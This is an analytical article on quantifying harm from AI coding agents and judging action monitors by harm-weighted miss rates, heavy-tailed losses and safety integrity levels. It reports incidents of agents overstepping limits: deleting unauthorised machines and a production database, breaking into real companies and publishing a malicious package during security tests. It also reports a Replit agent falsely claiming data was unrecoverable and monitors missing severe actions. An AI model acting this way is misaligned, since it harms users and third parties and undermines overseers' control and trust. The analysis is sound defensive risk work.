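Anthropic has published figures for the upper end of the scale. It had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

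Neither figure is a rate for all sessions, because the pipeline picks out sessions that look suspicious. If *f* is the share of auto mode sessions that the pipeline flags, and *u* is the share of unflagged sessions that contain serious harm, then

overall rate = *f* × 2.4% + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

Anthropic doesn't report *f* or *u*. If the pipeline flagged one session in a thousand, the flagged sessions would contribute 24 serious cases per million total sessions, and if it flagged one in a hundred, they would contribute 240. The unflagged sessions could add many more, since even a tiny *u* applies to nearly all the traffic. Comparing the two modes is more defensible than interpreting either number alone, but it still assumes that the pipeline flags sessions equally well in both modes and that people use both for similar work.

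Estimating the number of harmful proposals from these harms also requires the miss rate in each severity band. The 2.4% presumably describes harm that remained after auto mode had blocked what it could, and the damage recorded by Tang and colleagues happened despite whatever prompts and checks the developers were using.

#### Changes from one model to the next

The distribution also changes from model to model. OpenAI replayed the same internal coding sessions with two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the newer model is more persistent. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. An organisation that measured its harms in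 July and then switched models would have had a poor estimate by September.

Harms can become less frequent overall without falling equally at every level of severity. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share of it. Most of these violations are harmless, but in some, agents ran destructive commands without authorisation.

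### Incidents of different sizes

The harm done by the agent in Anthropic's log that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches is near the middle of these scales, because other people rely on shared branches but a colleague who has a copy can often restore them. The OpenAI system card describes a slightly worse case. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work on one of the machines.

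In July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but a rollback worked. Because the data was recoverable, the incident would probably fall below level 9 on Apollo's rubric, although the command would have been the same without a working backup.

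Near misses also count as harmful proposals, even though they cause no damage. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A survey of actual damage would omit this incident, but if the commands had run, it could have been among the most expensive in the survey.

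#### Break-ins to outside systems

The most serious documented cases come from security testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the machines had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

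- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
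- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on.

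The two reports rank the cases differently. In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 break-in had the most serious impact. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how far that model had gone. Both judgements are reasonable, since the first is about damage and the second is about the model's conduct. An organisation estimating its losses needs to know the damage, but one deciding whether to trust a model with more access should probably care more about its conduct.

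Anthropic's searches also show how hard it is to estimate how often such events happen. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same incidents and the fourth case, seven runs in all, or one in 69 million. It found nothing else as severe. Neither figure applies to ordinary coding. The runs in the first search were security exercises in which the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Most of the transcripts in the second showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to cause this kind of harm.

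Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are a reason not to assume that monitors catch every action that could cause the most severe harms.

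#### Searching for rare harms

Researchers can also search for severe harms deliberately. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmless computer tasks, keeping each request innocent, until an agent did something dangerous. In one example, the user wanted a restricted account on a machine, and the agent enabled password logins for the whole system. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the method succeeded with up to 72.5% of the starting points in one group of tasks. Because the method kept refining the requests until something went wrong, this percentage measures how easy such harms are to find and can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

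### Heavy tails and the tail index

Jones and colleagues call these harms "long-tail", meaning that they are rare and seldom turn up in ordinary use. A heavy tail is something more specific. It is a distribution in which very large losses are rare, but not rare enough to be negligible in the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *L* exceeds some amount *x* is

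*P*(*L* > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)ᵃ, for *x* at or above *x*₀.

Here *x*₀ is the smallest loss the formula covers, and the exponent *a* is the tail index. Each time *x* becomes ten times larger, the chance of a loss exceeding it falls by a factor of 10ᵃ, so a smaller tail index means a heavier tail. Losses above $1 million are a hundred times rarer than losses above $100,000 when *a* = 2, but only ten times rarer when *a* = 1.

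The mean of this distribution is *a* × *x*₀/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. If we divide the losses into tenfold ranges, such as $1,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $100,000, each range contributes 10 to the power (1 − *a*) times as much to the expected loss as the range below it. When *a* is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total. When *a* is exactly 1, they are all equal, and when *a* is lower, they grow, so in both cases the total is infinite.

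| Tail index *a* | Chance that a loss exceeds 100 × *x*₀ | Mean | Variance | Contribution of each tenfold range, compared with the one below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 × *x*₀ | finite | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 × *x*₀ | infinite | 32% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 25 | infinite | infinite | 200% |

The variance, which measures how widely losses scatter around the mean, is infinite when *a* is 2 or less. The mean may still exist, but an average of past losses approaches it slowly. Halving the typical error of that average takes eight times as many incidents when *a* = 1.5, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. A company with a few years of records may have an average that looks stable only because no very large loss has happened yet.

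An organisation can lose roughly no more than it is worth, so the true mean of its own losses is finite, but with a low tail index the mean depends heavily on where that limit lies. Suppose *a* is 0.7. If the organisation can lose at most 1,000 times *x*₀, its average loss is about 24 times *x*₀. If it can lose a million times *x*₀, the average is about 208 times *x*₀. In both cases the median loss is below 3 times *x*₀, so it is almost impossible to estimate the average from everyday incidents. The limit also applies only to the organisation's own losses. A calculation that counted only Anthropic's losses would omit those of the companies whose systems Claude broke into, which had no part in the tests.

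### What data breaches suggest

Data breaches are a natural comparison, since leaked secrets and customer records are among the worst harms an agent can cause. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette studied how many people's identity records were lost in each breach. They estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, which would make the mean loss per breach infinite. The index was about the same for organisations of different types and sizes.

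Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found a less extreme distribution in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016). Breach sizes in a popular public dataset were log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. A log-normal distribution can have a long upper tail, but its mean and variance are always finite, and its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. The two can look nearly identical over the range where most data lie. They differ most for breaches larger than any yet recorded, where there are no data to decide between them.

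Both studies count records, and a breach of ten million records doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much as a breach of one million. If cost grows as the number of records raised to a power *k*, a tail index of *a* for records becomes *a*/*k* for cost. For example, if a hundredfold increase in records raises the cost only tenfold, *k* is one half. An index of 0.7 for records then becomes 1.4 for cost, so the mean cost is finite even though the mean number of records is infinite.

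In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), Eling and Wirfs took monetary cyber losses from a database of operational losses and modelled the extreme ones separately from what they call the cyber risks of daily life. The same separation seems sensible for coding agents. There is no obvious reason why the curve that describes broken builds should also predict the size of a leak, and a curve fitted to all incidents together would depend almost entirely on the small ones.

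### Scores are not losses

None of the studies of coding agents described here records losses in money, so none yields a tail index. Severity scores can't replace monetary losses because they are ordinal, meaning they rank harms without specifying how far apart they are. On a ten-point scale, one harm at level 9 costs as much as 64 harms at level 3 if each step doubles the cost, but as much as a million if each step multiplies it by ten. Both assumptions are compatible with the same scores, and therefore with the same average score.

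The figures from Tang and colleagues show how much depends on the prices. Of their 1,372 episodes of system damage, 11 were hard to reverse. Suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution, and that the smallest hard-to-reverse loss is *r* times the smallest loss that counts as system damage. Then

*a* = log(1,372/11) / log(*r*).

If *r* is 10, the tail index is 2.1, and both the mean and the variance are finite. If *r* is 100, the index is 1.05, and the mean is only just finite. If *r* is 1,000, the index is 0.7, the same as Maillart and Sornette found for breaches. Sampling error matters less than the value of *r*. With *r* at 100, the confidence interval around the 11 episodes gives an index between about 0.9 and 1.2. These values are only illustrations, because two categories can't show whether the losses follow a Pareto distribution at all, but the same data can imply a fairly mild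 tail or an extreme one, depending on *r*.

Better counts of incidents would therefore not settle the question unless someone also estimated what each incident costs. Even the companies that sell monitors find this difficult. Apollo Research acknowledges that the cost of a particular bad action is complicated to quantify, which makes it hard for buyers to judge what a monitor is worth to them, and is working on better estimates. For now, an organisation has to estimate these costs itself, starting with the cost of losing each system its agents can reach.

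## What does one overall catch rate tell us when a few harms carry most of the loss?

An organisation can use an overall catch rate to work out how many harmful actions will get past its monitor, but not how much loss those actions will cause. A monitor that catches 99.9% of harmful proposals can leave over a hundred times as much expected loss as one that catches 81%, if the first misses large harms and the second misses only small ones.

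### An invented organisation

No organisation has published both how often its agents cause harm and what that harm costs, so the calculations from here on use an invented software company whose coding agents can reach source code, production systems and customer records.

| Severity band | Example | Harmful proposals a year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss | Share of loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
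| Minor | An uncommitted file that someone must rewrite | 10,000 | $100 | $1 million | 1.5% |
| Moderate | A shared branch that takes a team days to restore | 500 | $10,000 | $5 million | 7.6% |
| Major | A long outage of the main product | 10 | $1 million | $10 million | 15.2% |
| Catastrophic | A leak of all customer records | 0.05 | $1 billion | $50 million | 75.8% |
| Total | | 10,510.05 | | $66 million | 100% |

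The losses are what the company could expect if every harmful proposal ran. A frequency of 0.05 a year means one catastrophic proposal every 20 years on average. In a year without one, the expected loss is only $16 million, so the company's accounts would usually understate its risk.

The numbers are made up, but the spread of losses is realistic for security incidents. In this example, harms of at least $1 billion are about 210,000 times rarer than harms of at least $100. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.76 would give the same ratio. Maillart and Sornette found a similar index, 0.7, for data breaches, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. We don't know whether the harms done by coding agents are spread as widely.

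### Two monitors

Suppose the company can choose between two monitors. Monitor X catches every minor and moderate harm but no severe ones. Monitor Y misses many minor harms but very few severe ones.

| | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minor harms missed | 0% | 20% |
| Moderate harms missed | 0% | 5% |
| Major harms missed | 100% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophic harms missed | 100% | 0.02% |
| Overall catch rate | 99.9% | 80.7% |
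| Harmful actions that run each year | 10 | 2,025 |
| Expected yearly loss | $60 million | $0.51 million |
| Harm-weighted miss rate | 90.9% | 0.8% |

The harm-weighted miss rate is the share of expected loss that the monitor lets through. X's rate is about 118 times Y's, even though Y lets through about 200 times as many harmful actions.

Developers might still prefer X because they would see fewer than one harmful action a week, compared with about 39 under Y, nearly all of them small. The company would notice the ten $1 million incidents a year under X, but those make up only a sixth of the expected loss that X leaves. The rest comes from the catastrophic band, and there is a 61% chance that a given decade contains no catastrophic proposal.

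A team could end up with X without intending to if it tuned its monitor on a random sample of the company's harmful proposals. In that sample, 99.9% of the examples would be minor or moderate, so the team could reach an excellent catch rate without ever improving on the other 0.1%.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) criticises the usual classification measures because they ignore the money lost, and sets a separate decision threshold for each transaction according to its costs. A bank knows the size of a transfer before it decides, whereas an action monitor usually has to estimate how much harm a command could do.

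### Where the difference comes from

The gap between the two miss rates has an exact formula. For each harmful proposal, let *m* be the chance that the monitor misses it and *c* the loss if it runs. Write E for the average over all harmful proposals. The average loss per proposal is E[*c*] without a monitor and E[*mc*] with one, so the harm-weighted miss rate is E[*mc*]/E[*c*]. By the definition of covariance,

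E[*mc*] = E[*m*] × E[*c*] + Cov(*m*, *c*).

Dividing both sides by E[*c*] gives

harm-weighted miss rate = overall miss rate + Cov(*m*, *c*)/E[*c*].

The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to miss the more expensive harms, negative if it tends to miss the less expensive ones, and zero if its misses have no linear relation to cost. The average loss per harmful proposal at the invented company is $6,280. For X, the covariance is about $5,703, which adds 90.8 percentage points to an overall miss rate of 0.1%. For Y, it is about −$1,161, which subtracts 18.5 points from an overall miss rate of 19.3%.

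Economists use the same algebra, called the Olley–Pakes decomposition, to study productivity. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, splits average productivity, weighted by market share, into an unweighted average and a covariance between share and productivity. The covariance shows whether larger firms tend to be more productive.

With losses this unequal, even a weak relationship between cost and misses has a large effect. The covariance term can also be written as

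correlation of *m* and *c* × standard deviation of *m* × (standard deviation of *c*/E[*c*]).

At the invented company, the standard deviation of the losses is about 347 times their mean. Because the losses vary so much, a correlation of only 0.085 between loss and being missed by X is enough to raise the miss rate from 0.1% when all harms count equally to 91% when they are weighted by loss.

### How much the largest harms carry

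Four bands with a fixed price each are a crude model. A Pareto distribution allows harms of every size and gives a simple formula for how concentrated the losses are. If the tail index *a* is above 1, the share of harms that exceed a size *x* is *P* = (*x*₀/*x*)ᵃ, and the share of total loss they carry is *W* = (*x*₀/*x*)ᵃ⁻¹. Eliminating *x* gives

*W* = *P*^(1 − 1/*a*).

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this result for wealth, using an exponent that is one larger than the tail index.

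| Tail index *a* | Loss carried by the largest 1% of harms | Loss carried by the largest 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 32% |
| 1.05 | 80% | 72% |

With a tail index of 1.2, the largest 1% of harms account for 46% of the expected loss. A monitor that missed only those harms would have a catch rate of 99% and leave 46% of the loss, while one that caught nothing else would remove 46% with a catch rate of 1%. With an index of 3, the largest 1% account for just 5% of the loss, so the overall catch rate is a much better guide to how much loss a monitor prevents when the tail is light.

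Suppose instead that the monitor misses harms of every size equally often, and its maker cuts the miss rate tenfold. The number of missed harms and the expected loss both fall tenfold. The chance of a very large loss in any year also falls about tenfold, whatever size counts as very large. But the size of the worst loss in a typical year falls by a different factor.

The largest of *n* harms from a Pareto distribution is typically around *x*₀ × *n*^(1/*a*). Dividing *n* by ten therefore divides the typical largest loss by 10^(1/*a*), as long as many harms still get through each year. This factor is 3.2 when the index *a* is 2, 6.8 when it is 1.2, and 27 when it is 0.7.

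If coding agents propose 10,000 harmful actions a year, with a smallest loss of $100 and a tail index of 1.2, a monitor that misses 10% of them leaves a median largest yearly loss of about $43,000. A monitor that misses 1% leaves a median of about $6,300. Expected loss falls tenfold between the two, but the median largest loss falls only about sevenfold, so a company that judged the improvement by its worst incident each year would see a smaller gain than the drop in expected loss. If the index were below 1, the median largest loss would fall more than tenfold.

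### When the mean is infinite

When the tail index is 1 or less, the formula for *W* no longer applies because the mean loss is infinite. This makes the denominator of the harm-weighted miss rate infinite. The numerator is also infinite for any monitor that misses a fixed share of the largest harms.

Real records always have a finite average, but Chen and Wang point out that when the underlying mean is infinite, the sample average keeps growing towards infinity as data accumulate. It also varies enormously from one sample to the next. According to *Power-laws in economy and finance*, when the mean is infinite, a few items hold a substantial share of the total, however many items there are. With an index of 0.7, the total of a large sample is on average only about 3.3 times the largest single loss. A harm-weighted miss rate computed from past incidents would then depend mostly on whether the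 monitor had caught the few largest.

One solution is to cap the losses at what the organisation is worth, which makes the mean finite again. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, compare three ways of doing this. An analyst can exclude losses above the cap and rescale the rest, count every larger loss as equal to the cap, or use their own method, which adjusts the distribution smoothly so that it approaches the cap. With an index of 0.7 and a cap at a million times the smallest loss, the mean is 208 times the smallest loss, as before, if larger losses are counted as equal to the cap, but only about 145 times if they are excluded.

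The level of the cap can matter more. If losses start at $100 with an index of 0.7, a monitor that catches everything below $1 million and misses everything above it will miss only 0.16% of harmful proposals. When losses above the cap are counted as equal to it, the monitor's harm-weighted miss rate is 66% with a cap of $10 million, 92% with a cap of $1 billion and 98% with a cap of $100 billion. As the cap rises, this rate approaches the monitor's miss rate for the largest harms, about which there is the least evidence. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give "varying or even misleading results". A cap is still reasonable if the organisation bases it on a real limit, such as its own value, and publishes it with the result.

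The alternative to using the average loss is to use exceedance frequencies, which are how often per year a harm of at least a given size gets through. These are finite however heavy the tail is.

| Harms a year of at least | No monitor | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 10,510 | 10 | 2,025 |
| $10,000 | 510 | 10 | 25 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

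If one monitor had the lower frequency in every row, anyone who prefers smaller losses would choose it, without estimating a mean. Chen and Wang call this comparison stochastic order and note that it always works for infinite-mean risks. Expected shortfall, a standard risk measure that averages the worst few per cent of outcomes, can fail because that average may also be infinite.

X is better in the first two rows and Y in the last two, so the company has to decide which rows matter more. That is easy here, because the extra small harms under Y cost less than half a million dollars a year, while X does nothing about a billion-dollar loss. The choice could be difficult between two more similar monitors, but the company would at least see what it was giving up with each.

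### When a single rate is good enough

An overall catch rate is still useful when misses don't depend on severity. The covariance between misses and severity is then zero, so the overall miss rate equals the harm-weighted one, however unequal the losses are. Even if the mean loss is infinite, the two rates agree when losses are capped at any finite value.

The overall rate is also a safe estimate if the monitor misses severe harms less often than minor ones, because it then overstates the remaining loss. For Monitor Y, it gives an estimate of 19.3%, when only 0.8% of the loss remains. The published results for Watcher Live and Codex's reviewer suggest that real monitors are stricter with harms that look severe. The assumption that monitors miss fewer of the severe harms is much less secure when the command text hides the harm.

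We can't confirm either assumption from the overall rate. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harms in every band at the invented company, leaving an expected loss of $0.66 million. If its miss rate doubles to 2% for catastrophic harms alone, the expected loss rises by 76%, to $1.16 million. The overall miss rate rises by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point because catastrophic proposals are rare.

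A single rate is more useful for spotting when a new version of a monitor has got worse. A developer can rerun the same test set after each change and compare overall rates, which use every case. At a miss rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points with 1,000 harmful cases but about 13 points with only 20 severe ones, so a rate for the severe cases alone would reveal only the largest changes. The developer should still look at each severe case that changes from caught to missed, since an improvement on minor cases could easily hide a few of these in the overall rate.

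The comparison also works only if the test set and the way of counting stay the same. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) gives an example from tests of TS-Guard, a model that classifies agents' steps as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.902 when every step counted equally but 0.719 when every interaction did. F1 depends on how common the harmful cases are, and because harmful interactions were longer, they supplied about 72% of the steps but only 37% of the interactions. TS-Guard told safe from unsafe at least as well when interactions counted equally, with a balanced accuracy of 0.776 compared with 0.754 by step.

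Perhaps the best argument for a single rate is that severity labels are unreliable. To calculate an overall catch rate, people only have to judge whether each action was harmful. To calculate a rate for each severity band, they also have to judge how harmful it was, and the experts in the study by Tang and colleagues often disagreed about that.

Labelling errors distort measured miss rates most in bands with few real cases. If the invented company's graders mislabelled one minor harm in 10,000 as catastrophic, they would add one false case a year to the 0.05 real ones, and about 95% of the cases labelled catastrophic would be minor. Monitor Y's measured miss rate for the band would be 19% instead of 0.02%, and X's would be 4.8% instead of 100%, so the company would wrongly conclude that X was the safer monitor for catastrophic harms.

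The most severe band contains so few cases that people can check all of them. The medical benchmark NOHARM partly does this. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) calls attributing severe harm "inherently noisy". It counts a harm as severe only if all three physicians who rated it did so, and otherwise moves it down a tier. This keeps most false cases out of the severe tier, but it also demotes real ones that a single physician underrated. For a monitor, it would be better to investigate such disagreements than to settle them automatically, because demoting a real catastrophe is a serious mistake.

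### Severity-weighted scores

A severity-weighted score is meant to keep the convenience of one number while counting worse harms more heavily. NOHARM tests the advice that AI systems give on 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them. A system makes an error if it recommends something harmful or omits something the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24 and combine the results into an F1 score.

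The researchers chose these weights by searching a grid for a region in which small changes barely affected the ranking of the AI systems, not by estimating how much worse a severe harm is. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They then chose the lowest weights that reached 0.95. This is a sensible way to build a leaderboard that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, but a stable ranking isn't necessarily ordered by expected harm, and the score can't be read as a share of harm prevented.

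The invented company would choose the wrong monitor if it used the same weights. If each minor harm has a weight of 1, each moderate harm 8, and each major or catastrophic harm 24, and harms are counted as often as they occur, X has a weighted miss rate of 1.7% and Y has one of 15.5%. These weights increase far too little with severity for losses in the ratio 1:100:10,000:10,000,000. If each band's weight were the same multiple of the one below, that multiple would have to be at least about 15 for Y to have the lower weighted miss rate.

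However, few testers would use a set with 200,000 minor cases for every catastrophic one. They usually include extra severe cases, and this acts as a weight of its own. To reproduce the harm-weighted miss rate, the weight of each test case in a band should be proportional to

(harmful proposals a year in the band × average loss)/(number of test cases in the band).

If every band has the same number of test cases, the correct weights for the invented company are 1:5:10:50, and weights like NOHARM's are fairly close to these. A weighted score therefore means little unless its publisher also reports what share of the test cases falls in each band.

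#### Claude Code's auto mode under six sets of weights

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Ajar* how different weights change the results of real products. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, Slack and office work, and generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need. They then tested whether five defences, including Claude Code's auto mode, would allow each call. The main score is the weighted share of unneeded calls that a defence allows. The weight is 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user's own data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money.

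| Weights | Auto mode | Permission Assistant | CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 53.7% | 20.7% | 11.0% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 34.8% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 30.1% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| 1, 3, 9, 81 | 27.9% | 6.7% | 9.2% |

All three columns are for defences that used Claude Sonnet 5 to make or prepare their decisions. Auto mode's score falls by almost half between the first row and the last, so the calls it allows are mostly the milder ones. This is the same negative covariance as Monitor Y's, on a smaller scale. Tripling the weight of the worst tier lowers the score from 30.1% to 27.9%, which implies that auto mode allowed less than 27.9% of the calls in that tier. Many of the calls were harmless, such as an unnecessary check of a bank balance, so these scores aren't miss rates for harmful proposals. Sharma and colleagues also had to instruct the agent to propose the calls.

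Auto mode has the highest score under all six sets of weights tested, so the choice of weights doesn't matter to a buyer comparing it with the other defences on this test. The order of the other two defences in the table does depend on the weights. CaMeL, which tracks where the data in each call came from, allows about half as many unneeded calls as Permission Assistant, which uses a language model to predict what the user would permit. With the default weights, Permission Assistant scores slightly higher, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

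Switching from the default ranking to the unweighted one changes the order of 9 of the 55 pairs among 11 combinations of defence and model (Kendall's tau is 0.67). Switching to any of the other four sets of weights, all of which rise with severity, changes the order of two to six pairs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their results depend more on the order of the tiers than on the exact weights. That seems fair for the weights they tried, but the steepest of them makes the worst calls only 81 times as important as the mildest, whereas the ratio at the invented company is ten million.

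#### Stable rankings and unstable scores

Changing how errors are weighted can change methods' scores even when it hardly changes their ranking. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) examines AI systems that answer questions about medical images and can leave the uncertain ones to a person. It measures the share of the workload a system could handle while keeping its weighted error rate within a limit. On one dataset, with a limit of 20%, replacing equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9 roughly halved that share for every method tested. On another dataset, the share rose slightly. The ranking of methods within each dataset stayed almost the same.

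A stable ranking may be enough for a company to choose between two monitors, but not to decide whether the better one is safe to rely on, because that depends on how high that monitor scores. For that decision, the weights have to reflect the company's own losses, which a benchmark's publisher can't know.

Any weighted average also lets good results in one place make up for bad results in another. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests the advice AI models give to people in particular life situations, reports harm separately from its overall score because a fluent answer could otherwise compensate for unsafe advice. In a monitor's average, a large improvement on moderate harms could similarly hide a small decline on catastrophic ones.

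### Catch rates by severity

Publishing a catch rate for each severity band avoids having to choose weights. Each organisation can then combine the rates using its own harm frequencies and losses, or keep them separate.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports catch rates by severity for AI agents that review code. It tested four combinations of agent and model on 174 proposed code changes, each containing a real bug. The overall catch rates ranged from 18% to 33%, but all four combinations caught high-severity bugs most often and low-severity ones least often. If the same is true of action monitors, the covariance between miss rate and harm is negative, and their overall miss rates overstate the share of the loss they let through.

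This is fairly weak evidence about action monitors, because finding a bug in a code change is a different task from deciding whether a command may run. The severity labels also came from a language model, which based them on the description of each bug and its eventual fix. Only about 12 of the 174 bugs were low severity, so the rates for those bugs are very uncertain.

Severity bands can also be too broad. A band's catch rate is an average over harms of different sizes, so the covariance formula applies within the band too. The problem is most serious in the top band, which usually has no upper limit. If harms follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2, the harms above any threshold follow one with the same index, so the largest 1% of harms in the top band carry 46% of its expected loss. Splitting the band would let us test whether the monitor misses these harms more often, but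 only if each part still had enough cases.

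## How do safety integrity levels turn a tolerable frequency of harm into an allowed miss rate?

Safety engineers calculate the allowed miss rate by dividing the number of harms of a certain size they can tolerate in a year by the number of times a year they estimate the safeguard will have to prevent one. If a company can tolerate one long outage every 20 years, and its agents propose ten actions a year that would each cause such an outage, its monitor may miss one in 200 of those actions.

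The method comes from chemical plants, railways and other industries that rely on automatic protection. Their common standard, IEC 61508, sorts safeguards into four reliability classes called safety integrity levels, or SILs. The calculation carries over to action monitors almost unchanged, but the levels carry over much less well because a SIL also requires evidence about the safeguard's design that is hard to produce for a large language model.

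### Deriving the rule

The driver of a British train has to keep a lever pressed down. If the driver collapses and lets go, the emergency brakes come on within a second or two. Engineers call the collapse a demand on the safeguard, and the chance that the brakes don't respond is the probability of failure on demand. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) estimates that there is less than one such demand a year across the whole system. A device that failed once in 10,000 demands would therefore fail at most about once in 10,000 years, which Ladkin considers far stricter than necessary. But in 2003, a device of this kind in Australia didn't stop a train after its driver had a heart attack, and seven people died.

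For an action monitor, each harmful proposal is a demand, and the miss rate is the probability of failure on demand. If agents make *n* harmful proposals a year in a severity band and the end-to-end miss rate is *m*, then *n* × *m* harms a year get through. A company that can tolerate *t* of them needs *n* × *m* to be no more than *t*, so

allowed miss rate = *t*/*n*.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, uses the same relation with different terms. In its explanation, reprinted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the hazard rate equals the demand rate times the average probability of failure on demand. Engineers often quote the inverse of the allowed miss rate, *n*/*t*, as the risk reduction factor, so an allowed miss rate of one in 200 is a risk reduction factor of 200.

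The IEC adds that the relation holds only if the safeguard is sufficiently independent of the equipment it protects. Otherwise the fault that creates the demand may also disable the safeguard. Coding agents and their monitors have a similar weakness, because a vague request can mislead both. The multiplication still works if testers measure *m* on the agent's own harmful proposals, since any shared misunderstandings then count as misses. It can fail badly if they measure *m* on planted commands, because no user request seems to excuse those commands and so mislead the monitor.

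If other safeguards stop a share *r* of the harms that the monitor misses, the allowed miss rate rises to *t*/(*n* × (1 − *r*)). Suppose a company can tolerate 25 damaged branches a year, and its agents propose 500 actions a year that would each damage one. If copies on colleagues' machines make 80% of the missed actions harmless, the allowed miss rate rises from 5% to 25%. The company has to measure *r* on the harms the monitor misses, because a second safeguard that fails in the same cases would add little. The calculations below assume that *r* is zero.

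IEC 61508 calls for a separate calculation for each hazardous event, and Ladkin warns that this can obscure the total risk. If an air traffic control system has 100 independent subsystems, each allowed one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the whole system is allowed one in ten million hours. A company that applied its limit for catastrophes separately to leaks, lost backups and poisoned software updates would accept three times the risk it intended. Each limit here therefore covers all the harms in a band combined, across all of the company's agents.

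### Who decides what is tolerable?

IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, based on society's current values, but it doesn't supply tolerable frequencies. Ladkin objects that the definition doesn't specify who accepts the risk or how anyone would find out what those values are.

Many British engineers use the framework in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. The framework extends an approach first developed for nuclear power stations and divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce it. A tolerable risk is one that society will live with to gain some benefit, as long as someone is controlling it properly. HSE stresses that "tolerable" doesn't mean "acceptable",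 and that some people may still object to having the risk imposed on them.

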